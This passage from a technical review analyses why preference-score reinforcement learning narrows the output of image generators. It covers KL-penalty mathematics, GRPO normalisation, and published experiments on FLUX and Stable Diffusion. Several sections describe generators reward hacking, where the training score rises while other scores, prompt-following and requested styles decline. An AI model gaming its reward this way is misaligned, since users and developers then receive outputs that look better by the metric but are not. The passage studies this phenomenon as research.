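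Both points follow from the ratio formula, but neither makes collapse inevitable, because the outcome depends on the size of the score gaps relative to $\beta$. When scores are equal, training only preserves the starting model's narrowness. Training can even increase variety. Suppose a model draws marble kitchens 80 percent of the time and farmhouse kitchens 20 percent, and the farmhouse kitchens score 0.02 higher. At $\beta \approx 0.014$ the two become equally common, and the effective number of modes rises from 1.6 to 2. Farmhouse kitchens dominate only if the penalty is weaker than this. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reversal in a small simulation with scores of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted that the more likely output would change at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

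A different reward could also avoid the problem. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the same objective recovers a full mixture of modes if the reward is higher for outputs the starting model produces too rarely and lower for those it produces too often. A preference predictor can't provide such a reward, because its score doesn't depend on how often the model makes an image. The title's "designed to" is therefore fair for a weak penalty combined with a preference predictor's score, but too broad for KL-regularised reinforcement learning in general.

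In the paper's own experiments, the output narrowed more than the formula predicts in one case and less in another. In the first, a language model received a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2", and 0 for anything else. Under the formula, the two answers should have kept their starting ratio. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer, usually the "1" that the starting model favoured. Something in the training process, and not just the optimum, must have removed the other answer. In the second, a language model trained with GRPO on creative questions raised its average reward from 10.94 to 14.80, while the number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96, a difference well within the margin of error.

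Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence is responsible. The version above is the reverse KL, and swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the forward KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, attributes collapse to reverse KL, which it describes as mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that reverse KL has this reputation because of cases where a simple distribution, such as one Gaussian, is fitted to a complicated target. A flexible model can match a target with many modes by minimising either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction.

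They also derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty, $\beta\,p(x)/(\Lambda - r(x))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the kitchen example with $\beta = 0.002$, the marble island has a probability of 93 percent, the farmhouse 5 percent and the galley 2 percent. The forward penalty keeps more variety than the reverse penalty at the same weight, but most of the variety is still lost.

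### Training without a penalty

Developers sometimes leave out the KL penalty because it slows the rise in score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, analyse this case for image generators. They divide the possible images for a prompt into modes, where mode $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the output and an average score $\bar r_k$, and describe training by the equation

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

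where $t$ is training time. A mode grows if its average score is above the model's overall average and shrinks if it is below. As the better modes grow, they raise the overall average, so modes that were once above it fall below and start to shrink. In the end, the best-scoring mode has all the weight, however small its lead.

The exact solution to this equation has $w_k(t)$ proportional to $w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$, which is the KL formula with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Under this equation, training for longer without a penalty takes the model through the same distributions as gradually weakening a penalty. The three kitchens have the shares given in the table for $\beta = 0.01$ at $t = 100$, and for $\beta = 0.002$ at $t = 500$. Stopping early can therefore preserve variety in much the same way as a penalty.

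The equation assumes that the modes and their average scores don't change during training, that a single mode has the highest average score and appears at least occasionally at the start, and that the network can shift weight between modes without side effects. It also leaves out the randomness of sampling a few images at a time. Liu and colleagues state the equation without deriving it from GRPO's update.

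Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a somewhat different equation. They assume that the model stores one adjustable number for each possible outcome and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Then for any two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

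$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average. In the mode-weight equation, the right-hand side would be just $a_i - a_j$. The extra factors of $p_i$ and $p_j$ favour outcomes that are already common.

Suppose the farmhouse makes up 70 percent of the output and scores 0.29, the marble island makes up 10 percent and scores 0.30, and the galley makes up 20 percent and scores 0.26. The average score is 0.285. Under the mode-weight equation, the marble island's share grows relative to the farmhouse's from the start. Under the softmax equation, the farmhouse's term is $0.7 \times 0.005 = 0.0035$ and the marble island's is $0.1 \times 0.015 = 0.0015$, so the farmhouse's share at first grows relative to the marble island's, even though the marble island scores higher. The same effect makes the more common of two equally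 good modes grow relative to the other, which may be what happened to the language model that always answered "1".

The common mode gains weight relative to equally rewarded modes only while some worse outcome still has weight to lose, and it gains more slowly as that outcome disappears. If every outcome had the same reward, every $a_i$ would be zero and nothing would change. Sinha and colleagues, however, call this kind of collapse inevitable, even among outcomes with equal rewards.

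### Narrowing within a mode

Both equations treat a mode as a fixed collection of images, but the images within a mode can also change. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out an example in which each mode is a Gaussian cloud in the compressed space where the image model operates. Cloud $k$ has centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the score falls with the squared distance from a single best point $z_t$. Applying the KL formula gives another set of Gaussian clouds. With $\lambda$ for the weight of the score, define the pull toward the best point as

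$$s = \frac{2\lambda\sigma_0^2}{\beta + 2\lambda\sigma_0^2}$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the penalty weakens. Each cloud's variance becomes $(1-s)\,\sigma_0^2$, and its centre moves to $(1-s)\,\mu_k + s\,z_t$. If $s$ is ½, every cloud loses half its variance and every centre moves halfway toward the best point, which also halves the distance between any two centres. Modes can therefore converge without any of them disappearing. All three kitchens might survive, for example, but with the same glossy surfaces and the same light. Real scores are not so simple, since they have many peaks and depend on more than distance from one ideal image, but the example shows that counting the surviving modes can underestimate the loss of variety.

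### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

GRPO doesn't use the scores directly. For each image in a group, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours that image:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

For scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They are the same for scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, where the gaps are a hundred times larger. The update is therefore equally strong whether one image is far better than another or practically identical in quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and show that the size of the update is proportional to $1/\mathrm{std}(r)$.

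Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty, because GRPO rescales the scores but not the penalty. In the original units of the score, the effective penalty weight is $\beta$ times the standard deviation. For the three kitchens, the standard deviation before training is about 0.008, so a nominal $\beta$ of 0.01 acts like 0.00008 and moves practically all the probability to the marble island. As the images in a group become more alike, the standard deviation usually falls, which weakens the penalty further. HPSv3's scores narrow during training, as described earlier, and this would make an update based on the same score gap about 30 percent larger.

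Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev separately on two predictors. With UnifiedReward, the scores rose quickly while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, the scores also kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group, and the researchers suggest that the resulting greater magnification made training fail sooner. This is plausible, but the predictors also have different biases, so one run with each can't establish it. The magnification may also have been unusually large, because all eight images in a group started from the same noise and would have had similar layouts.

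Normalisation better explains the speed of a model's drift than its direction. It multiplies every gap between scores in a group by the same factor, so it can't by itself favour dark images over bright ones. If the images in a group are equally good, most of the differences between their scores are random and cancel out over many groups, but a small, consistent bias, such as a slightly higher score for darker pictures, doesn't.

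A further experiment complicates this explanation. Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it outscored. This greatly reduced the dark drift. But when four scores are evenly spaced, their win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 normalise to the same advantages as the scores themselves, so win rates magnify trivial gaps just as much. Win rates change the advantages only when the scores are unevenly spaced. With scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.310, the best image has an advantage of 1.70 by score but 1.34 by win rate. The improvement may therefore have come from limiting the influence of such outliers rather than from removing the illusory advantage.

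### Early steps and the KL penalty

Variety in image generators arises mostly in the early denoising steps, which settle the layout. Liu and colleagues measured this by generating images that shared some of their denoising steps and then diverged. Images that shared more steps were more alike as measured by DreamSim, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 percent of the total change.

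The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps. At each one, the sampler adds random noise of size $\sigma_t$, and the penalty is the squared distance between the trained and starting models' predictions, divided by $\sigma_t^2$ and the step size. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the penalty for changing the predicted velocity by a given amount is proportional to

$$\frac{1-t}{t}$$

where $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image). The factor is 0.11 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 9 at $t = 0.1$. A change that affects the layout therefore incurs about one eightieth of the penalty for an equally large change to fine detail. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way round, because it leaves variety unprotected while preventing harmless improvements to detail.

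The argument is right about how the penalty is allocated across steps, but a model can't avoid the penalty by changing the early steps. The penalties over all the steps never sum to less than the KL divergence between the two models' finished images, at least when the images come from the same noisy sampler. A model that drops the farmhouse and galley kitchens therefore incurs a total penalty of at least 0.69, whichever steps it changes, and the deeper problem is that 0.69 is a small penalty.

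The timing of the KL penalty also can't explain the collapse that Liu and colleagues observed in their own comparison model, because they trained that model without one. Their measurement shows where variety normally arises in a generator. To show that reward training removes variety there, researchers would have to restrict the training to early or late steps and compare the results.

### Collapse at constant entropy

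Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Researchers training language models often add a bonus for high entropy in the choice of each next word, so that the model keeps trying different words. Tan, Liu and colleagues prove in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (May 2026) that the corresponding bonus has no effect on flow models.

During reinforcement learning, the sampler produces each new image by taking the network's prediction and adding Gaussian noise. The entropy of that step, called the policy entropy, is

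$$H_t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\!\big(2\pi\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image's compressed representation and $\Delta t$ is the step size. Training changes the network's prediction, which is the centre of the Gaussian, but the developers fix its width in advance. None of the quantities in the formula depends on the network, so the policy entropy stays constant throughout training.

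A one-step model that outputs a single number shows how variety can still disappear. The starting noise $z$ has variance 1, and the sampler adds further noise with variance 0.01. If the network passes $z$ through unchanged, the outputs have variance 1.01. If it returns 0 for every $z$, their variance is only 0.01. The entropy of the step is the same in both cases because it measures how uncertain the output is once $z$ is known, not how much the outputs differ from one another.

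Tan and colleagues confirmed the result on FLUX. The policy entropy hardly changed while the images became more alike. The Vendi score for 100 images per prompt fell from 5.1 to 2.8, and with the usual entropy bonus it still fell to 2.7. Developers who monitor policy entropy, as they might for a language model, would see no warning of collapse.

The paper's explanation of what does cause the collapse is less convincing. It rewrites the training gradient as the gradient of two reverse KL divergences, one from a target that favours high-scoring images and one from the model before the update. It then attributes the collapse to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. But the two divergences have opposite signs, so everything cancels except the expected advantage. The identity is correct, but it is only another way of expressing that training raises the average score.

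### Flawed scores and correct scores

A generator can lose variety because the score is flawed or because training maximises a correct score one image at a time. The dark images in the *Pref-GRPO* experiment came from a flawed score, which rose as the pictures got worse. A better predictor would correct that, but it would not help with the kitchens, where the marble island may be the most popular choice and the only fault is that the model draws nothing else.

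In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a correct score in a task without images. A program moves a point across a square and receives a reward that depends on where it stops. The reward is correct by construction and has four equally high peaks. After training with GRPO, the program's output was all on one peak, with an average reward of 6.96, close to the maximum of about 7.07. A program that visited the tops of all four peaks equally often would have scored just as well, so maximising the reward did not require abandoning three of them. As with the language model that answered "1", the training process itself must have made the program settle on one option.

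The two causes also tend to affect different kinds of variety. The KL formula applies to each prompt separately. With a correct score and a weak penalty, a model would draw the same Rococo painting for every seed when asked for Rococo, and the same photograph when asked for a photograph. It would lose variety between seeds but keep the variety that users request. It would lose requested variety too only if the score favoured one look regardless of the prompt, as HPSv3 does when it scores clean pictures above the ugly ones that prompts describe, or if what the network learned on one prompt carried over to others.

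The mathematics shows that a flawless preference score is not enough to protect variety, and that a weak penalty can turn a slight preference into near-total dominance. It can't show how much a real generator's output will narrow. That depends on how much the scores of real modes differ and how long the developers train, which are inputs to the equations, and on how changes to a shared network spread between prompts, which the equations leave out. Experiments can help distinguish the causes of narrowing by asking people to judge single images as the score rises. If people like the images less, the score is flawed. If they like each image more while the set becomes more repetitive, a better predictor alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

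## Experiments that train a generator on one preference score

To measure how much diversity a real generator loses, researchers train one to raise a single score, then generate images from the same prompts with the original and trained versions. They compare the two versions on the training score, on other scores not used in training, and on image diversity. If the training score rises and the other scores stay flat, the generator has probably learned to exploit one predictor, and its images may be no better. The result also depends on which of several methods developers use to update the model's weights from the score.

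### Passing the score's gradient back through the image

A preference predictor is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. It can then carry the calculation back into the generator, find how each weight affects the score, and adjust the weights to raise it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their version of this method DRaFT. It maximises

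$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, $c$ for the prompt, $x_T$ for the starting noise and $r$ for the score.

Their generator took 50 steps to make an image. Backpropagating through all 50 takes a lot of computing, and the gradient can grow out of control. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps, and $K=1$ raised the score most for a given amount of computing. ReFL, the method that Xu and colleagues used with ImageReward, is similar. It stops at a randomly chosen late step, uses the network to predict the clean image in one jump, and scores the prediction. If ReFL always stopped at the last step, it would be the same as DRaFT-1.

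DRaFT-1 can change an image's layout as well as its fine detail. It calculates updates only at the last step, but the network uses the same weights at every step, so each update also changes the early steps, which settle the layout.

### Reinforcing the steps that led to a good image

The gradient method needs a differentiable score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, which needs only the score's value, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They used it with rewards as simple as the size of the compressed image file.

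DDPO treats each denoising step as a random choice. The sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step, so the probability of the step it actually took has an exact formula. The update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(x_0, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image. Every step on the way to an image gets credit in proportion to the image's score, including steps that had no effect on it. This makes learning slow. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT than with DDPO.

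Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO apply the same idea to flow models. They use the group-relative advantage instead of the raw score and limit how much one update can change the probability of any step.

McAllister and colleagues point out that most of the random noise in these steps is unrelated to the score, so reinforcing it pushes the model in arbitrary directions. During their long Flow-GRPO run, the model's style kept changing. At epochs 670 and 1000, it drew most prompts in a simple cartoon style. At epoch 830, it covered images with horizontal stripes, which had disappeared by epoch 835. A generator can therefore stop following requests for a style even when the style it uses instead doesn't score higher. Measurements from a single checkpoint may also be unrepresentative.

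### Learning from fixed pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate predictor. It takes recorded choices between two images and makes the chosen image more probable relative to the rejected one. The method follows from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. With $p$ for the starting model and $q$ for the trained one, that formula gives each image a score of $\beta \ln(q/p)$ plus a constant. In the Bradley-Terry loss the constant cancels, which leaves

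$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{q(x_w)}{p(x_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{q(x_l)}{p(x_l)}\right)$$

for a chosen image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$. Diffusion-DPO applies this to image generators. Nobody can easily calculate the probability that such a generator assigns to a given image, so the method uses how accurately the network predicts noise added to that image as a substitute.

With enough data, this loss on fixed pairs has the same optimum as KL-penalised training on a perfectly fitted predictor, so in theory a small $\beta$ concentrates the output just as strongly. In practice the loss of variety may be milder, because training on fixed pairs never samples from the changing model. A mode therefore can't gain extra updates just because the model has begun to produce it more often.

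McAllister and colleagues compared several of these methods by how far they raised PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their own method reached 23.76. The best DPO-style method, which generated new pairs during training, finished 0.61 points lower, which corresponds to a predicted 65 percent preference for images from their method. Training on fixed pairs did no better. The comparison did not measure diversity, so it does not show whether the smaller gain came with a smaller loss of variety.

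### Reports from 2023 and 2024

Clark and colleagues published one of the earliest reports of lost variety. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The images improved at first, but eventually the methods produced only very similar, high-scoring images. They called this reward hacking and took it as a sign that the reward was deficient.

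That experiment is less informative about preference predictors because its reward, the LAION predictor, ignores the prompt. The highest-scoring image is the same whether the user asks for a dog or a horse, so a generator can maximise the score by drawing one picture for all 45 animals. A preference predictor should at least give a horse a lower score when the prompt is "dog".

Kang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with diversity measures. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION score with DRaFT, ReFL and DDPO, using three random seeds. DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but the images' diversity and their match to the prompt fell sharply. DDPO lost diversity quickly without reaching comparable scores. In an example trained with DRaFT-1, the animals gradually turned into abstract textures and the backgrounds became almost identical. Collapse therefore doesn't require a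 training signal from the early denoising steps. Kang and colleagues also trained on HPSv2, a true preference predictor. For that experiment, they discuss how the methods compared at equal scores but not how much diversity each one lost.

Other work from this period focused on quality. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward or PickScore. With too much training, the images matched their prompts less well and looked worse. They also collected human judgements of whether 27,500 images matched their prompts. On prompts that specified a number of objects, such as "three deer", PickScore scored a matching image above a non-matching one only about 73 percent of the time, and ImageReward 66 percent, so a generator trained on either would often receive a higher reward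 for the wrong number. By October 2024, researchers were studying mode collapse itself, as in *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024), which builds on DDPO.

### FLUX.1 Dev trained on HPS-v2.1

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far. They trained FLUX.1 Dev with Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO, a more recent method that adds known noise to an image and scores the model's reconstruction. They used each method twice, once with HPS-v2.1 alone and once with HPS-v2.1 combined with CLIP. The table gives results for the training score, PickScore (which was not used in training), GenEval (an automatic check of objects, counts, colours and positions) and the four DivGenBench scores. Higher is better for every score except face similarity, where lower is better.

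| Model | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | GenEval | Face similarity (IDS) | Style coverage (ASC) | Layout variety (SDI) | Photographic variance (PVS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, before training | 0.310 | 0.240 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.239 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.241 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
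| SRPO, HPS | 0.296 | 0.241 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.239 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| SRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.310 | 0.240 | 0.659 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

Flow-GRPO raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367. During the same training, style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044 and photographic variance fell from 0.408 to 0.168. DanceGRPO raised the score almost as much and reduced variety less, but variety still fell on all four measures. In the published examples, both methods produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and failed to produce dark or black-and-white pictures when the prompts specified them.

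The other scores suggest that much of the gain in HPS-v2.1 was reward hacking. With scores multiplied by 100, as is usual, Flow-GRPO's gain is 5.7 points, which would predict that more than 99 percent of people prefer the trained model's images. PickScore changed by only 0.1 points, which predicts a nearly even split. If people did prefer the new images almost unanimously, PickScore should have risen too. The LAION-style aesthetic score fell from 6.42 to 5.89, while ImageReward rose slightly, from 1.67 to 1.70.

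The trained models also followed their prompts less well. GenEval scores fell from 0.663 to 0.517 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.522 with DanceGRPO. This affects how to interpret the diversity results, which Chen and colleagues describe as a general loss of generative diversity. Style coverage, face similarity and photographic variance measure only variety requested in the prompt, so style coverage would fall if a model ignored the word "Rococo", even if it still drew a new composition for every seed.

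Only the layout score compares images made from the same prompt. It fell from 0.563 to 0.389 with Flow-GRPO, meaning the average overlap between object positions rose from 44 to 61 percent. Miscounted objects are unlikely to explain the fall, since counting mistakes tend to raise this score and the trained models probably made more of them. Flow-GRPO therefore also seems to have reduced variety between seeds, at least in layout.

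People could see the loss of requested variety. Chen and colleagues asked 20 evaluators which model best showed the range specified in a set of prompts without repetition. For lighting and colour, the evaluators picked the original FLUX 26.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. For style, they picked the original 18.2 percent of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6 percent.

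The training prompts may have contributed to the loss. They came from HPSv2's dataset, whose rewritten prompts contain fewer requests for particular artists or lighting, so the generator's training included few such requests.

### Adding CLIP, and the exception of SRPO

When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to the reward, Flow-GRPO kept 58 percent of its gain in HPS-v2.1, and its loss in style coverage shrank by about two thirds. Its GenEval score recovered to 0.636, close to the original score. CLIP would probably lower the reward for a glossy photograph when the prompt asked for Rococo.

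DanceGRPO's results are harder to explain. Adding CLIP to the reward improved the faces, lighting and layout in its images, but style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108. Even the CLIP score was slightly lower with CLIP in the reward (0.286) than without it (0.293), so the extra reward evidently didn't work as intended.

SRPO is the clearest evidence that preference training doesn't always reduce variety. Training with SRPO on HPS-v2.1 alone raised style coverage from 0.179 to 0.234, made faces less alike and made layouts slightly more varied. Of the diversity scores, only photographic variance fell, from 0.408 to 0.352. But HPS-v2.1, the score SRPO was supposed to raise, also fell, from 0.310 to 0.296. The SRPO run lasted 20 steps, as its developers recommend, while the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO runs lasted 300. The result doesn't show that a model can gain much on the preference score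 without losing variety.

Across the six trained models in the table, the final HPS-v2.1 score correlates at −0.90 with style coverage. The models with the highest scores mostly covered the fewest styles, as the mathematics predicts. However, six runs from one starting model can't establish a general law, and Chen and colleagues' own method combined a higher score with higher coverage.

### PickScore against a vision-language reward

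In experiments published in March 2026, McAllister and colleagues tested whether the choice of reward matters by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and with their own algorithm, using three rewards. The first was PickScore. The second came from asking Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, whether the image matched its caption, and converting its confidence in "yes" over "no" into a score from 0 to 100. The third added a tenth of that score to PickScore. The researchers turned off guidance and the KL penalty in the main runs so that neither could hide differences between the algorithms.

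All three rewards reduced diversity, PickScore fastest and the vision-language reward slowest. One likely reason is that the vision-language reward is based on a yes-or-no question, so its score has a ceiling. A marble kitchen and a farmhouse kitchen can both match the prompt "a kitchen" almost perfectly and get nearly the same score, whereas PickScore can still score one well above the other.

The speeds are not a fair measure of how much diversity is lost under each reward, though. PickScore was the easiest reward to raise with both algorithms, so after the same number of epochs it had been optimised further than the others. The scores have no common scale, so the runs cannot be stopped at an equal amount of improvement. McAllister and colleagues did compare the two algorithms at equal scores on the same reward. Their algorithm reached any given score much sooner than Flow-GRPO, but lost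 about as much diversity.

McAllister and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence that diversity can fall while individual images improve. Training on PickScore reduced diversity but raised the HPSv2 score, which was not used in training. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on HPS-v2.1 left PickScore almost unchanged. The results may differ because McAllister and colleagues started without guidance, from poor images that could still improve a lot. HPSv2 and PickScore were built from the same starting network and may share some biases, so ratings by people would be stronger evidence.

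Starting without guidance makes the loss of diversity look larger than it would be for most users, whose images are already less diverse because they use guidance. In one example, after moderate training without guidance, the model's images were about as diverse as the original model's images with guidance, and they had more detail. But when McAllister and colleagues repeated the training with guidance on, diversity fell further. Training with their method for much longer than 200 epochs also reduced diversity and made the colours steadily more saturated.

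Restoring Flow-GRPO's default KL penalty preserved clearly more diversity but somewhat lowered prompt-following and preference scores. The results depended strongly on the penalty's strength.

### The DiverseGRPO baselines

Liu and colleagues kept guidance on, so their runs are closer to ordinary use. Before testing their own method, they used Flow-GRPO to train two starting models on two rewards. The table gives the average DreamSim distance between images and the FID between the trained model's images and the starting model's.

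| Starting model | Reward | DreamSim distance | FID from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 0.128 | 56.2 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | PickScore | 0.138 | 68.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 0.163 | 34.0 |

Liu and colleagues don't list the starting models' DreamSim distances beside these figures, but their training curves show diversity falling as the quality score rises. The FID column shows how far training moved each model, but it can't distinguish a loss of diversity from other changes, such as every image becoming brighter.

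Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore left its images more alike and further from the original than training on HPSv3 did. This fits McAllister and colleagues' finding that PickScore reduces variety quickly. HPSv3 may not be the safer reward, however, because it is unknown whether the two runs had improved the images equally. HPSv3 also did worst of the predictors in Guo and colleagues' test of deliberately ugly images, so it may preserve differences between seeds while suppressing styles that users request.

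These baselines show what happens when developers train heavily on one score without a KL penalty. A developer who used the penalty and stopped early would probably lose less diversity.

### Cases where variety survived

SRPO's gain in style coverage is one of several favourable results. With CLIP in the reward, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both produced slightly more varied faces than the original FLUX. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore followed requests for ugly or unconventional images about as often as the original did, so preference training does not always make a model worse at following such requests.

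These experiments do not compare training on fixed pairs with reinforcement learning at equal levels of improvement. Researchers could train copies of one model with each method, stop when people preferred each copy's single images to the original model's equally often, and then measure how much the images varied between seeds. If training on fixed pairs preserved more variety, the repeated sampling in reinforcement learning would be a likely cause of the difference. Comparing final checkpoints would not settle the question, because a method that barely changes the model will also preserve its variety.

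### Who ran the baselines

Most of these figures come from researchers promoting a different method. Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues each proposed a way to preserve diversity, so each had reason to want the existing methods to do badly. The comparisons could be biased even without dishonesty, since researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method than its rivals.

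Chen and colleagues used the official code for all their baselines, but took Flow-GRPO's settings from a configuration for PickScore and applied them to HPS-v2.1. Settings that work for one score may not suit another, because the effective strength of a KL penalty depends on how widely the scores vary. Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage, but a well-tuned run may have lost less.

McAllister and colleagues were also promoting their own method, but they reported that it lost as much diversity as Flow-GRPO at equal scores. This is the most credible evidence that the loss is real, because the result did not help them promote their method. Tan and colleagues also measured a fall in the Vendi score on FLUX, which supports the same conclusion.

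The exact size of the loss in diversity is much less certain, partly because two runs of the same method can give very different results. In a separate experiment by Kang and colleagues on the LAION score, with a limited number of scoring queries, one gradient-based method ended with an average DreamSim diversity of 0.32 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A single run could have suggested either near-total collapse or hardly any loss. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report one figure for each combination of method and reward, with no spread between runs, so small differences in their tables may be due to chance.

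The experiments also use few starting models. The studies from 2023 and 2024 used early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the recent comparisons of preference rewards use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 Dev. A model's variety before preference training depends on its earlier training and its guidance setting, so these percentages may not carry over to newer models such as FLUX.2, which their developers have already post-trained.

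## Using several scores to evaluate and to train

Researchers use several scores to evaluate finished models, and they also combine several scores into one reward to train models. In both cases, a second score helps only if it measures something the first doesn't. For example, Chen and colleagues could see the damage from training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 only because they also measured PickScore, GenEval and diversity.

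### Benchmarks with many scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced HEIM, an early benchmark that measured much more than image quality and match to the prompt. It compared 26 models on 12 aspects, including reasoning, originality, bias, toxicity and speed, using 62 sets of prompts and 25 measures. For each aspect, HEIM reports a win rate, which is the chance that a model beats another one picked at random. No model led on every aspect. DALL-E 2 had a win rate of 97 percent for match to the prompt but only 10 percent for avoiding gender bias, while minDALL-E, a much smaller model, had 15 percent for match to the prompt and 100 percent for avoiding gender bias.

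Lee and colleagues also had at least five people rate each image in their human evaluations, and found that automatic scores were poor substitutes for these ratings. CLIP score had a correlation of 0.42 with ratings of how well images matched the prompt, and the LAION predictor had a correlation of 0.39 with ratings of aesthetics. The correlation was somewhat higher for FID, at 0.59, but those raters judged whether images looked like real photographs, which is much closer to what FID measures than which image people like.

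Four of HEIM's measures are computed over a set of images: FID, the Inception Score, gender bias and skin-tone bias. The bias measures would detect a model that drew every CEO as a man, but none of the four would detect one that drew the same kitchen for every seed. The originality ratings wouldn't either, because people rated one image at a time.

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) fills this gap by scoring match to the prompt, text rendering, reasoning, style and diversity. It measures diversity as the mean pairwise DreamSim distance between images made from the same prompt. Among the 22 entries in its English-language comparison, GPT-4o came first or second on the other four scores and last on diversity, with 0.151. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the highest diversity, 0.429, but often ignored the prompt. *OneIG-Bench* therefore recommends comparing diversity only between models that follow prompts about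 equally well. For example, Kolors 2.0 and Show-o2-7B both scored 0.82 for match to the prompt, but 0.300 and 0.177 for diversity.

*Nucleus-Image* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, averages the five scores, which loses much of this information. The GPT-4o generator, listed there as GPT Image 1, averages 0.533, and Recraft V3 averages 0.502. If GPT Image 1 returned the same picture for every seed, its diversity score would be 0, but its average would still be 0.503, slightly above Recraft V3's. The report acknowledges its own model's low diversity (0.193) as a limitation, but readers could not infer this from the model's average of 0.522.

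Two large benchmarks from 2026 add many more scores but no measure of diversity. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by art-school graduates. The judge grades each image on up to 56 criteria, from anatomy to storyboarding, and a program averages the grades into five main scores and one overall score. The resulting ranking of 18 models agrees closely with human experts' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92 for Chinese prompts). But every grade comes from a single image, even for fairness, which HEIM measured partly on sets of images. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores match to the prompt, aesthetics and text rendering on 4,000 prompts in Chinese and English. Its table comparing 17 benchmarks has no column for diversity, although one of them, OneIG-Bench, measures it.

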